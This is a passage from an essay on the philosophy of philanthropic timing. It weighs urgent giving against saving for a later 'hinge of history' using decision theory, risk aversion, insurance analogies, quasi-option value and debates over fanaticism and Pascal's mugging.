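MacAskill's examples of passing resources on also fit the model. If the chance of choosing well is 60 per cent now and 80 per cent later, *k* is 0.75, and with *G* at 1 the threshold rises from 50 to 57 per cent. If the later person's best option may be either twice or half as good as today's, the threshold is 56 per cent when the two outcomes are equally likely, and 39 per cent when the better one has only a 10 per cent chance. These changes are small compared with the effect of loss rates.

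The examples also assume that today's option is gone by then. If it stayed open, the later person could always fall back on it, so they would have an option worth either 2 or 1. Waiting would then be worth 1.5 with an even chance of the better option and 1.1 with a 10 per cent chance, which is better than spending now in both cases. This is why keeping options open is usually wise. A hinge is an exception because waiting can't preserve an opportunity that is about to disappear.

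Learning about the date of the hinge could matter more. In the 200-year case with a 2 per cent chance of loss each year, the threshold is just over 11 per cent. For a donor who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that now is the hinge, spending a unit now is worth 0.10 and saving it is worth 0.116. Suppose the donor will find out for certain after five years whether now is the hinge, and that acting five years late does 80 per cent as much good. Ignoring five years of growth, waiting is then worth 0.196, almost twice as much as spending now. If there is only an even chance of finding out in time, waiting is still worth 0.156.

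For a donor with a credence of 30 per cent, spending now is worth 0.30. Waiting is worth 0.33 if the evidence is sure to come, but only 0.21 if there is a 50 per cent chance that it will. The higher the credence, the more reliable the expected evidence has to be for waiting to be better.

Cook and Corlouer tested something similar, which they called a fire alarm. In some versions of their model, the funder learns shortly before AGI arrives that it is coming and can spend on last-minute work. Six months' warning, with time to spend 10 per cent of the money, improved the result by 36 per cent, and a year's warning, with time to spend 20 per cent, improved it by 56 per cent. The prospect of a warning raised the best rate of spending beforehand rather than leading the funder to save more, which Cook and Corlouer thought was perhaps surprising. Their S-shaped curve may partly explain this, since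 last-minute work achieves more if earlier work has already brought success within reach.

Donors who wait can also learn which projects are best. Irlam (2017), in *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies*, calculated the best spending schedules for several causes and recommended delay while knowledge was still growing. The best schedule did only 19 to 29 per cent more good than spending at a constant rate.

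Lempel gave a reason to expect more learning. Many people he knew had given mainly to global health ten years earlier and had since moved to reducing existential risk, so they could hardly be confident that their views wouldn't change again in the next ten. But he also thought that an altruist in the 1950s or 1960s might well have chosen to work on preventing nuclear war or eradicating smallpox, which still look like good choices. Trammell agreed that there are arguments on both sides. He had already warned that it is easy to pick out in hindsight the people who turned out to be right. Like donors then, donors today don't know whether they will turn out to be right.

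Trammell accepted that this can't justify waiting forever. He suggested that if nobody discovered an important new consideration for a hundred years, it might be time to start giving. He hoped someone would apply optimal stopping, the mathematical study of such choices, to philanthropy. A rule like his would suit a donor who expects the hinge in the distant future, but a century is too long to wait for someone who fears that it will be over by 2050.

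## What does the comparison with insurance show?

People insure their houses without expecting them to burn down. Defenders of the asymmetry argument use this to explain why someone might act urgently while thinking that now is probably not the hinge. But a homeowner might buy insurance because the premium is no more than the expected loss (the possible loss multiplied by its probability), or might pay more than the expected loss because they are averse to risk.

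Suppose a homeowner has $400,000, including a house worth $300,000, and there is a 0.2 per cent chance that a fire will destroy the house this year, so the expected loss is $600. Someone who cared only about maximising their average wealth would buy full cover only if it cost less than $600. Insurers have costs, so they might charge $900, and an owner who pays that loses $300 a year on average.

The owner may still be right to pay, because money matters more to people who have less of it. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which makes every halving of a person's wealth equally bad. The fire would halve the owner's wealth twice, from $400,000 to $100,000. The highest premium worth paying, *P*, is the one that makes the owner as well off with insurance as without it:

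ln(400,000 − *P*) = 0.998 ln(400,000) + 0.002 ln(100,000)

This gives a premium of about $1,107, or 1.85 times the expected loss. The extra $507 comes entirely from risk aversion, and it almost disappears when the stakes are small. The same owner would pay barely more than the expected loss of 60 cents to insure a $300 bicycle against the same chance of loss.

The asymmetry argument works by multiplying probabilities by losses, and doesn't require risk aversion. In the earlier example, missing the hinge means a loss of 100 and a false alarm means a loss of 5. Someone with a 10 per cent credence that now is the hinge would avoid an expected loss of 10 by acting urgently, while accepting an expected loss of 4.5 from a false alarm. On equivalent terms, a homeowner would pay $270 for insurance with an expected payout of $600, which would be worth buying even without risk aversion.

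Risk aversion could matter to someone whose credence is below the threshold. At 1 per cent, acting urgently removes an expected loss of 1 but creates an expected loss of 4.95, which is like paying $2,970 to insure against an expected loss of $600. The homeowner in the example would pay far less. If donors, like the homeowner, would accept 1.85 times the expected loss to avoid a missed hinge, the threshold would fall only from 4.8 to 2.6 per cent.

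### Should an altruist be risk-averse?

The homeowner's reason for paying extra doesn't transfer easily to altruists. An extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many, but the thousandth person whose life you save has as much to lose as the first. In Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, a podcast interview, MacAskill accepts that if extra value counts for less in a world that already has plenty, an odd consequence is that a flourishing alien civilisation far away would make our own actions less important. Snowden (2015), *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences…*, a paper on whether to split donations between charities, argues more generally that risk aversion is unjustified when preferences are altruistic.

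The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a kind of risk aversion that avoids the problem with the aliens. In her theory, every life can count equally, but people may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. They start with the value of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function of its probability. If the function squares the probability, an even chance of an improvement gets a weight of a quarter. Someone who uses this function would rather save 30 lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 100 or none, because they value the gamble the same as saving only 25 lives for certain.

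In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) applies the theory to three programmes that do equal good on average. One reliably does a little good, one ("existential insurance") slightly reduces the chance of a massive disaster, and one (an "existential lottery ticket") slightly raises the chance of a massive benefit. People who give extra weight to bad outcomes prefer the insurance to the reliable programme, and the reliable programme to the lottery ticket. People who like risk rank the three in the opposite order. So attitudes to risk alone give nobody a reason to choose the reliable programme, although a dislike of unknown probabilities might.

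The first premise of the asymmetry argument covers both extinction and the loss of a flourishing future, but Buchak's theory would treat the two differently. Preventing extinction is like buying insurance if extinction is one of the worst things that could happen. Turning a good future into a superb one is more like buying a lottery ticket, and a risk-averse donor would value it less than a risk-neutral donor would.

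Risk aversion doesn't always make preventing extinction worth more. Suppose the future will either go very well or end in extinction, and a donor squares probabilities as before. Raising the chance of the good future from 90 to 91 per cent increases its weight by 1.8 percentage points, but raising it from 20 to 21 per cent increases its weight by only 0.4 points. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill put the dividing line for this attitude at a 50 per cent chance of a very good future, above which risk aversion strengthens the case for reducing extinction risk.

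That comparison is with projects that do a smaller but more certain amount of good, such as distributing bed nets against malaria. A donor choosing between acting urgently and saving for a later hinge is trying to prevent extinction either way. Suppose the losses of 100 and 5 stand for reductions in the chance of extinction, in parts per million. Acting urgently reduces the overall chance more if the credence that now is the hinge is 10 per cent, but saving reduces it more if the credence is 1 per cent. Anyone who prefers survival to extinction should choose the larger reduction, however risk-averse they are.

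Risk aversion doesn't change the threshold when there are only two possible outcomes. It could lower the threshold if early extinction is worse than late extinction, because humanity would also lose the centuries in between. The effect would be slight, since those centuries are a tiny part of the future longtermists hope for.

### When extinction isn't the worst outcome

Buchak also argues that people choosing for others should be especially cautious. Suppose an acquaintance has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle, and you don't know which. Heat would cure a spasm completely but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave some pain in either case. Buchak thinks that if you don't know how the person feels about risk, you should use ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely. We don't know how future people feel about risk either, so she concludes that decisions mainly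 affecting them should give much more weight to bad outcomes than to good ones.

This might seem to give longtermists a reason to pay extra for protection against extinction. But Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows that it can have the opposite effect, because survival carries a risk of something worse. His model has four possible futures:

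| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donation that reduces the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 makes each of the other futures slightly more likely. On average it adds about a billion years of extremely happy life, because a long happy future is a hundred times as likely as a long miserable one.

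If the donor is moderately risk-averse and raises probabilities to the power of 1.5, they value an even chance of 100 units at about 35. The happy future's weight then falls to about one in 32 million, while the miserable future's weight rises to about one in 7 million, nearly five times as much. In the model, this donor should therefore judge that reducing the chance of extinction makes things worse and that hastening extinction would be better.

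Pettigrew stays neutral about what to conclude, and says many people will treat the result as a reason to reject longtermists' moral assumptions. He finds that the result holds for any initial probability of extinction. It is less stable if donations also improve the future that survivors would have, or if art and knowledge make the happy future more valuable than the pleasure it contains. With the same risk attitude, multiplying the happy future's value by a little more than 2.5 would reverse the result.

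The result also depends heavily on the probability of the miserable future. If that is one in 30 million rather than one in 10 million, and nothing else changes, the risk-averse donor should try to prevent extinction after all. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of three. The model is therefore a poor guide to whether extinction would be good or bad, but it shows that preventing extinction isn't automatically the cautious choice. A donor worried about a miserable future could also try to make it less likely, which may be just as urgent if now is the hinge.

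In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2022) challenges the idea that respect for future people requires so much caution. He imagines two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, each with a welfare of 5. Tossing a coin would give one of them 11 and the other 0. Total welfare would certainly rise from 10 to 11, so someone who cares only about the total should toss the coin. But if Afryea and Beom-seok both square the probability of winning, each would value the toss at only 2.75 and refuse it.

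Respecting people's attitudes to risk therefore seems to mean looking at each person's prospects separately, rather than applying a cautious rule to the total, as Pettigrew's argument does. This is very hard when the choice affects who will exist, as any choice about extinction does. Mogensen argues that no known method works both for a fixed group of people and for groups whose members depend on the choice. He concludes that respect for others' attitudes to risk may be irrelevant to the long-run future. If so, longtermists who want to give up some expected value for safety need another justification.

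### Caring about making a difference

Some people give risk aversion as a reason not to work on preventing extinction, because they would rather help someone for certain than spend their careers on a danger that may never arise. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, point out that these people are averse to making no difference themselves, which isn't the same as being averse to bad outcomes. Hilary Greaves said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that humanity will either go extinct prematurely or it won't, and the chance that one person's work determines which is tiny.

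MacAskill has a test for whether a person cares about how things turn out or about the good they do themselves. In it, you are about to learn that either there was an existential catastrophe and you saved dozens of lives, or there was no catastrophe and you did no good at all. An altruist should hope for the second, even though it leaves them with nothing to be proud of.

Aversion to making no difference can also leave everyone worse off. Greaves and colleagues imagine two donors, Rio and Renzo, who can each choose a safe project or a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a little harm. The risky project saves either four lives or none, and if both donors choose it, exactly one of them will succeed. Someone who badly wants to avoid achieving nothing will choose the safe project. If both donors do so, they save four lives but cause some harm, when they could have saved four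 lives for certain and caused no harm by both choosing the risky project.

Similarly, if donors prepare for different possible dates of the hinge, most will turn out to have prepared for the wrong one, but that doesn't mean the group should have done something safer. The forum post *Better difference-making views* describes modified versions of the desire to make a difference that avoid some of these problems, for example by no longer using inaction as the baseline.

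A person who dislikes making no difference has no clear reason to act urgently rather than patiently. Urgent work may be wasted if the hinge comes later, and savings may be wasted if the hinge is now or if the fund collapses. Homeowners, by contrast, are usually glad if they never need to claim on their fire insurance.

### How acting urgently differs from buying a policy

Insurers know roughly how often houses burn down. If a company insures 100,000 similar houses and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of burning down in a year, it can expect about 200 fires a year. As long as the fires are independent, the number will usually be between 170 and 230. If each policy costs $900 and each fire leads to a $300,000 payout, the company collects $90 million and would pay out $69 million in a year with 230 fires.

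Nobody has a record of past hinges from which to calculate a premium, and estimates of the probability that now is the hinge differ by many orders of magnitude. A donor can still multiply the stakes by an average of the probabilities they find plausible, but that average depends on judgement in a way that the price of fire insurance doesn't. Humanity also can't pool its risk with thousands of similar civilisations, so there is no one to compensate it for the loss.

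Urgent action is more like repairing a house's wiring than insuring the house against fire. Insurance pays out after a fire, whereas repairs are useful only if they prevent one, and they may fail. A donor who acts urgently at a real hinge could choose the wrong project, or fund the right one and still not do enough. They would then suffer the catastrophe and have no money left for any remaining opportunities. Protection that might fail is worth less. If an insurer honoured only half its valid claims, the homeowner would pay at most about $553 for a policy, half as much as for a reliable one.

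The biggest problem with the comparison is that savings are insurance too. A family might keep some money in the bank in case a parent loses their job, even if they have a good use for it today. Similarly, a patient donor keeps a reserve in case the hinge comes later, and the premium is the good they could have done now. Someone with a 10 per cent credence that now is the hinge thinks a later hinge is 90 per cent likely, so keeping a reserve seems prudent.

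Each side can therefore call its own strategy insurance and the other side's strategy going uninsured, so the comparison doesn't show which protection is better value. To judge that, donors have to estimate the ratio of the losses, which depends in particular on whether a reserve would survive until someone needed it.

### Catastrophe insurance in climate economics

Economists have had a similar debate about climate change. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman thought ordinary cost–benefit studies paid too little attention to the most extreme possibilities. The online magazine UnHerd describes his view of climate policy as "a kind of planetary fire insurance".

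In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) roughly estimated a 5 per cent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10°C, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He based these figures on 22 scientific studies and on the effects of gases that warming might release from frozen soil. He called the figures "wildly uncertain", but he thought it was also arbitrary to treat a small, uncertain probability as zero.

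The uncertainty is part of his argument. People learn less about extreme events than common ones because they see them less often, so they can't rule out a "fat tail", in which the probability of a disaster falls only slowly as its size increases. If the probability halves each time the loss doubles, every doubling adds the same amount to the expected loss, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" gives conditions under which something like this happens. The value of safety then depends mainly on how bad the worst catastrophe could be, which people can't learn from past experience. In one of his examples, people would give up about 83 per cent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that ended life.

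This helps to answer someone who would ignore the hinge hypothesis because nobody can calculate its probability. It helps less in choosing when to act. In Weitzman's model, people give up ordinary consumption in exchange for protection. A patient donor who spent now would give up protection against a later catastrophe, whose worst cases may be just as extreme and uncertain. If the expected losses from a missed hinge and a false alarm are both unlimited, the donor has no ratio of losses to compare with their credence that now is the hinge.

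Weitzman recognised a version of this problem. He asked how to compare the fat tail of climate change with those of possible remedies, such as nuclear power or engineering the climate, and admitted that his theorem didn't show how much insurance to buy. He recommended doing more research into how likely the extreme cases were and preparing to reduce the danger quickly if they proved too likely. A longtermist who followed this advice would spend some money on research now and keep a reserve for emergencies.

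### Irreversible choices

Extinction is permanent, whereas people can often earn back money they have spent. This suggests a different reason for caution, which the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and which Claude Henry developed independently the same year. Arrow and Fisher studied irreversible decisions about the natural environment, and their result doesn't depend on risk aversion.

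The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost–benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. Suppose clearing it now is worth 200, including 120 from farming in the next period. Keeping the forest is worth 20 now, and then either 300 or 40, with equal chances, depending on what scientists discover in it. Keeping it forever is worth 190 on average, so clearing it now looks slightly better. But the owner can also wait for the discovery, then keep the forest if it is worth 300 or clear it if it is worth 40. Waiting is worth 230 on average, which is 20 now plus the average of 300 and 120.

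The 30 units gained by waiting are the quasi-option value, the value of being able to use information that arrives later. The owner gets them only because clearing the forest is irreversible and keeping it isn't. The size of this value varies in practice. According to the OECD, a study of Costa Rican forests found that quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world.

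For a donor, spending and saving are both partly irreversible. Money spent now won't be available for a later hinge, but if saving it lets humanity go extinct, there will be no later hinge to spend it on. Climate policy has the same difficulty. The OECD notes that delay can avoid wasting money on unnecessary controls, but it can also allow warming that nobody can reverse. Weitzman adds that the climate responds so slowly that by the time people learn they were wrong, it may be too late to correct the mistake.

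Extinction is more irreversible than spending, which supports the asymmetry argument. Survival, like keeping the forest, preserves the chance to learn what is worth doing.

How much a donor gains by waiting also depends on where the new information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher considered information that arrives with time whatever the owner decides. Some information about the hinge may arrive this way, such as news that a dangerous technology is developing faster than expected. But people may learn how to prevent an engineered pandemic only by paying for research and trying out defences, so if everyone saved their money until they knew what worked, they might never find out.

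The economics of irreversibility therefore favours urgent actions that leave later generations with more choices, as research and measures to prevent extinction usually do. It also gives people a reason to delay permanent steps, such as setting up a world authority over a dangerous technology, just as the owner of the forest has a reason to delay clearing it.

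## Does the argument justify too much?

According to the asymmetry argument, people should act on a claim they think is probably false, because so much would be at stake if it were true. Someone who predicts that the world will end next Tuesday could argue the same way. Defenders therefore have to explain why their argument supports acting urgently in case now is the hinge of history but doesn't support acting on every alarming prediction.

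### The Presumptuous Philosopher

In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Bostrom imagines that by the year 2100 physicists have only two plausible theories of everything left. One implies that the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The evidence favours neither, but a simple experiment will show which is false. A philosopher then tells the physicists not to bother, arguing that the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely to be true.

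The philosopher relies on the self-indication assumption, which treats your own existence as evidence that many observers exist. Bostrom thinks the story is a good reason to reject this assumption. He also imagines a wheel of fortune that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of creating a million people and otherwise creates one. If you know only that the wheel created you, the assumption implies that you should be about 99.9 per cent sure it created the million.

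In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković let the philosopher bet on a similar experiment. He will win $1,000 if the result favours the theory with more observers, and pay $10,000 if it favours the other. He loses, but the experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, so the physicists offer to repeat it. The philosopher still thinks his chance of being wrong is only about one in a million, and he takes the same bet again.

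Defenders of the asymmetry argument have raised a practical version of this case against their own argument. Suppose the philosopher thinks the two theories are equally likely, but acts as if the larger universe is real because his choices would have much greater effects there. In the same way, people could act urgently in case now is the hinge, without first studying which events set civilisation's course and how long their effects last. The defenders admit that this looks like cheating and that they have no very satisfying answer. They accept the consequence anyway, because they think people should consider both how likely a possibility is and how much depends on it.

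The practical philosopher is less presumptuous than Bostrom's philosopher. With even credences, he would expect to lose $4,500 on the bet, so he would refuse it. He would also have no reason to stop the experiment, since knowing the result would help him choose better. Similarly, people who act urgently can keep investigating whether now is the hinge.

But high enough stakes can make the investigation pointless. Suppose someone has a credence of 10 per cent that the hinge is now, a missed hinge loses 100 and a false alarm loses 5. They should switch to acting patiently if they find evidence that is a little over twice as likely if the hinge comes later than if it is now. If a missed hinge instead loses a million and a false alarm still loses 5, the evidence would have to be more than 22,000 times as likely. No realistic study would provide evidence strong enough to change this person's mind.

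A larger future doesn't by itself put a donor in the practical philosopher's position. The philosopher compares two universes of different sizes, but a donor compares two dates in the same future, so a larger future makes both spending too early and waiting too long worse mistakes. The ratio of the losses becomes extreme if money saved today would be almost useless at any later hinge, and people can investigate that without knowing how large the future is.

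Sceptics about the hinge face a version of the presumptuous philosopher objection too. In *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022), Häggström supposes that humanity is alone in the universe and has ended the risk of premature extinction. Physicists again have two theories, which this time differ on how long the universe will last, and so on how many people will ever live. A philosopher who uses the self-sampling assumption tells them that the theory with fewer people is a trillion times more likely, because a random person would be more likely to live this early if that theory were true.

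Häggström concludes that we are still confused about how to reason from our place in a population. The base-rate argument against the hinge hypothesis also uses the self-sampling assumption. MacAskill avoids the conclusion of Häggström's philosopher by accepting the self-indication assumption as well, but Bostrom's philosopher relied on that assumption.

### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

High stakes can also outweigh probabilities that nobody would normally take seriously. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. In his original story, which the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* entry summarises, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You almost certainly don't believe the threat, but even a tiny chance that it is real seems to make paying worthwhile.

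Bostrom turned the story into a dialogue, *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), in which the victim is the mathematician Blaise Pascal. The 10 livres in Pascal's wallet are worth as much to him as one happy day. In exchange for them, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, so his expected gain is 100 happy days, in return for money worth one. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), a mugger in a pub wants a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it.

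The physicist Ken Olum suggested a way to resist such offers, in a passage that Bostrom and Ćirković quote. If you refuse to give a stranger $1 today for a promise of $10 tomorrow, you must think the stranger has less than a 10 per cent chance of keeping the promise. If you would also refuse for a promise of $10 million, you must think the chance is less than one in 10 million. To refuse every such offer, you have to lower the chance you assign to the promise being kept at least as fast as the promised sum rises. This is a sensible way to treat offers from strangers, though Bostrom and Ćirković doubt that it helps with theories about the size of the universe.

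Some philosophers think we should accept a version of the mugger's reasoning. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) argues that any chance of a large enough good, however tiny, is better than a modest good you could have for certain. In his main example, you could spend $2,000 on bed nets and save one life for certain, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research will almost certainly fail, but it might allow infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. A fanatic would fund the research even if the chance of success were one in 10¹⁰⁰.

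Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive too, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when the fingerprint evidence had a one-in-100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was one in a million. He also thinks that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications. For example, which risks you should take today might depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, even though you can't affect it.

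*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how a series of reasonable choices can lead to a fanatical one. In its example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. Every trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them you are almost certain to die that night, because your ticket has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working.

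Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value risky prospects has one of three unwelcome features. It may recommend giving up something certain for a minute chance of a huge gain, which they call recklessness. It may allow you to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk, which they call timidity. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Being unsure which theory to accept doesn't help much, because if you handle the uncertainty by maximising expected utility, any credence in a reckless theory will make you reckless. The asymmetry argument applies the same kind of reasoning to dates instead of theories.

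Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also argues that nobody can satisfy every intuition against fanaticism without giving up some very plausible principle. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel instead blames formal decision theory. In his blog post *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), inspired by the devil's tickets, he argues that people can sometimes ignore the theory without being irrational, especially when the values are huge.

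#### Which credences are too small?

People don't have to settle this dispute to act on a 10 per cent credence that now is the hinge. The devil would need about 2,300 trades to reduce the chance to 10 per cent, but more than 41,000 to reduce it to 10⁻¹⁸, MacAskill's prior for a population of 10²⁴. Some philosophers avoid fanaticism by ignoring probabilities below a certain level. *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (Thorstad 2025) cites suggested thresholds of about one in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, one in a million from Émile Borel, and five in 10¹⁶ from Bradley Monton. Even a credence of 0.1 per cent is well above all of these.

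However, the chance that one donor's money will make the difference is much lower. Thorstad quotes an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the chance is proportional to the sum, a donation of $1,000 has a one in 100 billion chance, which Condorcet and Borel would ignore. Greaves and MacAskill reply that society as a whole can change the long-run future with a much higher probability. They add that people aren't fanatical for wearing a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, even though the risk of death is only about one in a million. In any case, the low chance is a reason to spend the $1,000 on bed nets rather than save it for a later hinge, when its chance of making the difference may be just as small.

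Suppose instead that a donor's credence that now is the hinge is only 10⁻¹⁸. The donor can either save a thousand lives today or fund work that, if now is the hinge, would reduce the chance of losing the whole future by one in a billion. If 10²⁴ people are still to come, funding that work saves an expected thousandth of a life. If 10⁴⁰ people are still to come, it saves an expected 10 trillion lives at the same credence. A donor who acted on that calculation would be reasoning as Pascal did in his wager, giving up a certain good for a tiny chance of a vastly larger one.

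But the credence should change as the estimated population rises. In the base-rate argument, the prior probability of being among the million most influential people is inversely proportional to the population, as Olum's rule requires, so the expected benefit stays at a thousandth of a life however large the future is. Other evidence, such as our living very early, may stop the credence from falling, but it also raises the credence far above 10⁻¹⁸. So the people most at risk of fanaticism are those who start with a tiny credence and then raise their estimate of the stakes without reconsidering that credence.

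### A modest probability without evidence

A credence of 1 per cent is high enough to avoid the mugger's kind of reasoning, but people still need a reason to hold it. Chappell defends his claim that even 1 per cent can be enough by drawing on a 2010 paper in which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that when an argument implies a disaster has a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is flawed may be far larger than that probability.

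Suppose you think there is a 1 per cent chance that the base-rate argument is mistaken, and you would give the hinge hypothesis a credence of 10 per cent without it. Your overall credence should then be about 0.1 per cent, even if the argument gives a figure of 10⁻¹⁸. MacAskill also appeals to the possibility of error when he calls the hinge hypothesis fishy, but he is thinking of errors in the case for the hypothesis, which are a reason not to make the credence high. This is compatible with treating possible errors in the base-rate argument as a reason not to make it minute.

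Thorstad calls the appeal to modest probabilities the "nontrivial probability gambit". He has argued that the time of perils hypothesis is implausible and that its supporters haven't provided enough evidence for it. He complains that some longtermists, instead of answering these objections, give the hypothesis a modest probability and point out that the expected stakes are still enormous. One of his examples is the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who calculates that if there is a 0.01 per cent chance that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ saves 10²⁸ lives in expectation.

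Thorstad replies that anyone can invent possibilities with high stakes. In his "time of carols", everyone in the future is tied up and has to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Since competing claims about the future can't all be true, most of the detailed ones must have very low probabilities. He thinks the time of perils could easily be one of these improbable claims. In the versions that imply the highest stakes, extinction risk is perhaps 10 to 20 per cent this century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million or even a billion years.

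Thorstad also warns against using the gambit repeatedly. If you give a 1 per cent probability to each of a dozen independent claims, the chance that they are all true is 10⁻²⁴. The asymmetry argument needs several claims to be true at once. Someone might think there is a 10 per cent chance that extinction risk is unusually high now, a 10 per cent chance that spending can reduce it, and a 10 per cent chance that no later opportunity will be nearly as good. If these are independent, the chance that all three are true is only 0.1 per cent.

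In the comments, Chappell protested that he had never tried to show that the time of perils has a probability of 1 per cent. He was criticising the "best model fallacy", the mistake of picking the most likely model and then calculating as if it were certain. He thought Thorstad had done this in an earlier paper by treating the hypothesis as unimportant because it was probably false. Thorstad answered that his academic readers already understood how uncertainty affects expected value. He said he had left out his own probabilities because his paper didn't contain enough evidence to justify them.

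They also disagree about who has to provide the evidence. Thorstad thinks people who give strong claims a substantial probability have to. Chappell thinks neither side can treat its own starting assumptions as the default, and he finds some of Thorstad's very implausible, such as his apparent certainty that people won't settle other star systems within two thousand years. Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that the time of perils could happen in many more ways than the time of carols. People also generally want humanity to survive, so they will try to make extinction less likely, but hardly anyone will try to bring about the time of carols.

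Chappell is right that we shouldn't ignore the hinge hypothesis just because it is probably false, but Thorstad is also right that nobody is entitled to assign it a probability of 1 per cent without evidence. For someone deciding whether to save resources for later, Thorstad's point about competing possibilities is stronger than his example of the time of carols suggests, because the possibility of a later hinge is harder to dismiss.

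Chappell's distinction between pro tanto and net stakes allows for such competing possibilities. A 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is a high pro tanto stake because it counts for a lot on its own, but the net stakes also depend on every other possibility. A commenter called TFD objected that people therefore have to consider those other possibilities before they know whether the high-stakes one should decide the matter. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) recommends something similar for speculative dangers from new physics. Before letting huge stakes sway them, people should set a lower limit on the probability and an upper limit on the impact, and look for other hypotheses whose expected impact is as high. A donor who did this for the hinge argument would soon find the hypotheses that the hinge comes later.

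#### Can the future be long without tiny risks?

Another commenter on Chappell's post thought that anyone with a substantial credence in the time of perils must also believe that the risk of extinction in distant centuries is extremely low, because otherwise humanity would be unlikely to survive for a very long time. Chappell suggested that the risk might be one in 1,000 in the 50th century and then halve every century. The commenter replied that the risk would then be about 10⁻¹⁸ by the 100th century, which also seems overconfident.

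The commenter soon withdrew the objection after realising that the risk can fall much more slowly. Suppose that, from the second century on, the risk in century *N* is 1/*N* for people who reach it. The chances of surviving successive centuries are then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so the chance of surviving all of the first *N* centuries is 1/*N*. The expected number of centuries is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, a sum that grows without limit. None of these risks looks implausibly low, since a species that had survived a million centuries would have good reason to think it could survive another.

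But this sum grows very slowly. If the future lasts at most a billion years, or 10 million centuries, the expected number of centuries is only about 17. The expected value of the future is enormous only if the future could last much longer than that, or if later centuries contain far more value than early ones.

The result is very different if the risk in century *N* is 0.1/*N*, which is 10 per cent this century and 0.2 per cent in the 50th. With the same limit of a billion years, humanity can then expect to last about 2 million centuries. Chappell's main point therefore still holds, because the expected future can be vast without any implausibly low risks. But this pattern doesn't make now the only time to act, because if humanity survives this century, it would still face a risk of about 18 per cent over the next nine.

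#### Credences without exact numbers

Anthony DiGiovanni raised a different problem under the same post. Chappell had argued that our possible cluelessness about the distant future hardly matters. In his view, sensible actions have positive expected value if some plausible models imply that they will do good in the long run and the opposite models are less plausible. DiGiovanni accepts that this reasoning might work for people with exact credences, but not for people whose evidence supports only a range of credences.

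Suppose your evidence only narrows the probability that now is the hinge to between 0.1 and 10 per cent. If wrongly waiting loses 100 units and wrongly acting urgently loses 5, acting urgently is better by 5.5 units at the top of the range and worse by about 4.9 at the bottom, so neither choice is better across the whole range. Adding a bonus of 1 unit for acting urgently doesn't change this, because it would still be worse by about 3.9 at the bottom. DiGiovanni calls this "insensitivity to mild sweetening". For someone with this range, the asymmetry argument might permit urgent action, but it couldn't require it.

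Chappell argues elsewhere in the discussion that refusing to assign a probability to a possibility amounts to giving it no weight. That doesn't fully answer DiGiovanni, because a person with a range of credences gives some weight to the possibility that now is the hinge. But this person still has to decide what to do with their money, and if they choose a single probability to help them decide, the ordinary threshold applies again. DiGiovanni's objection is strong because published estimates of the probability that now is the hinge differ by far more than a factor of 100.

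### Could every generation have argued this way?

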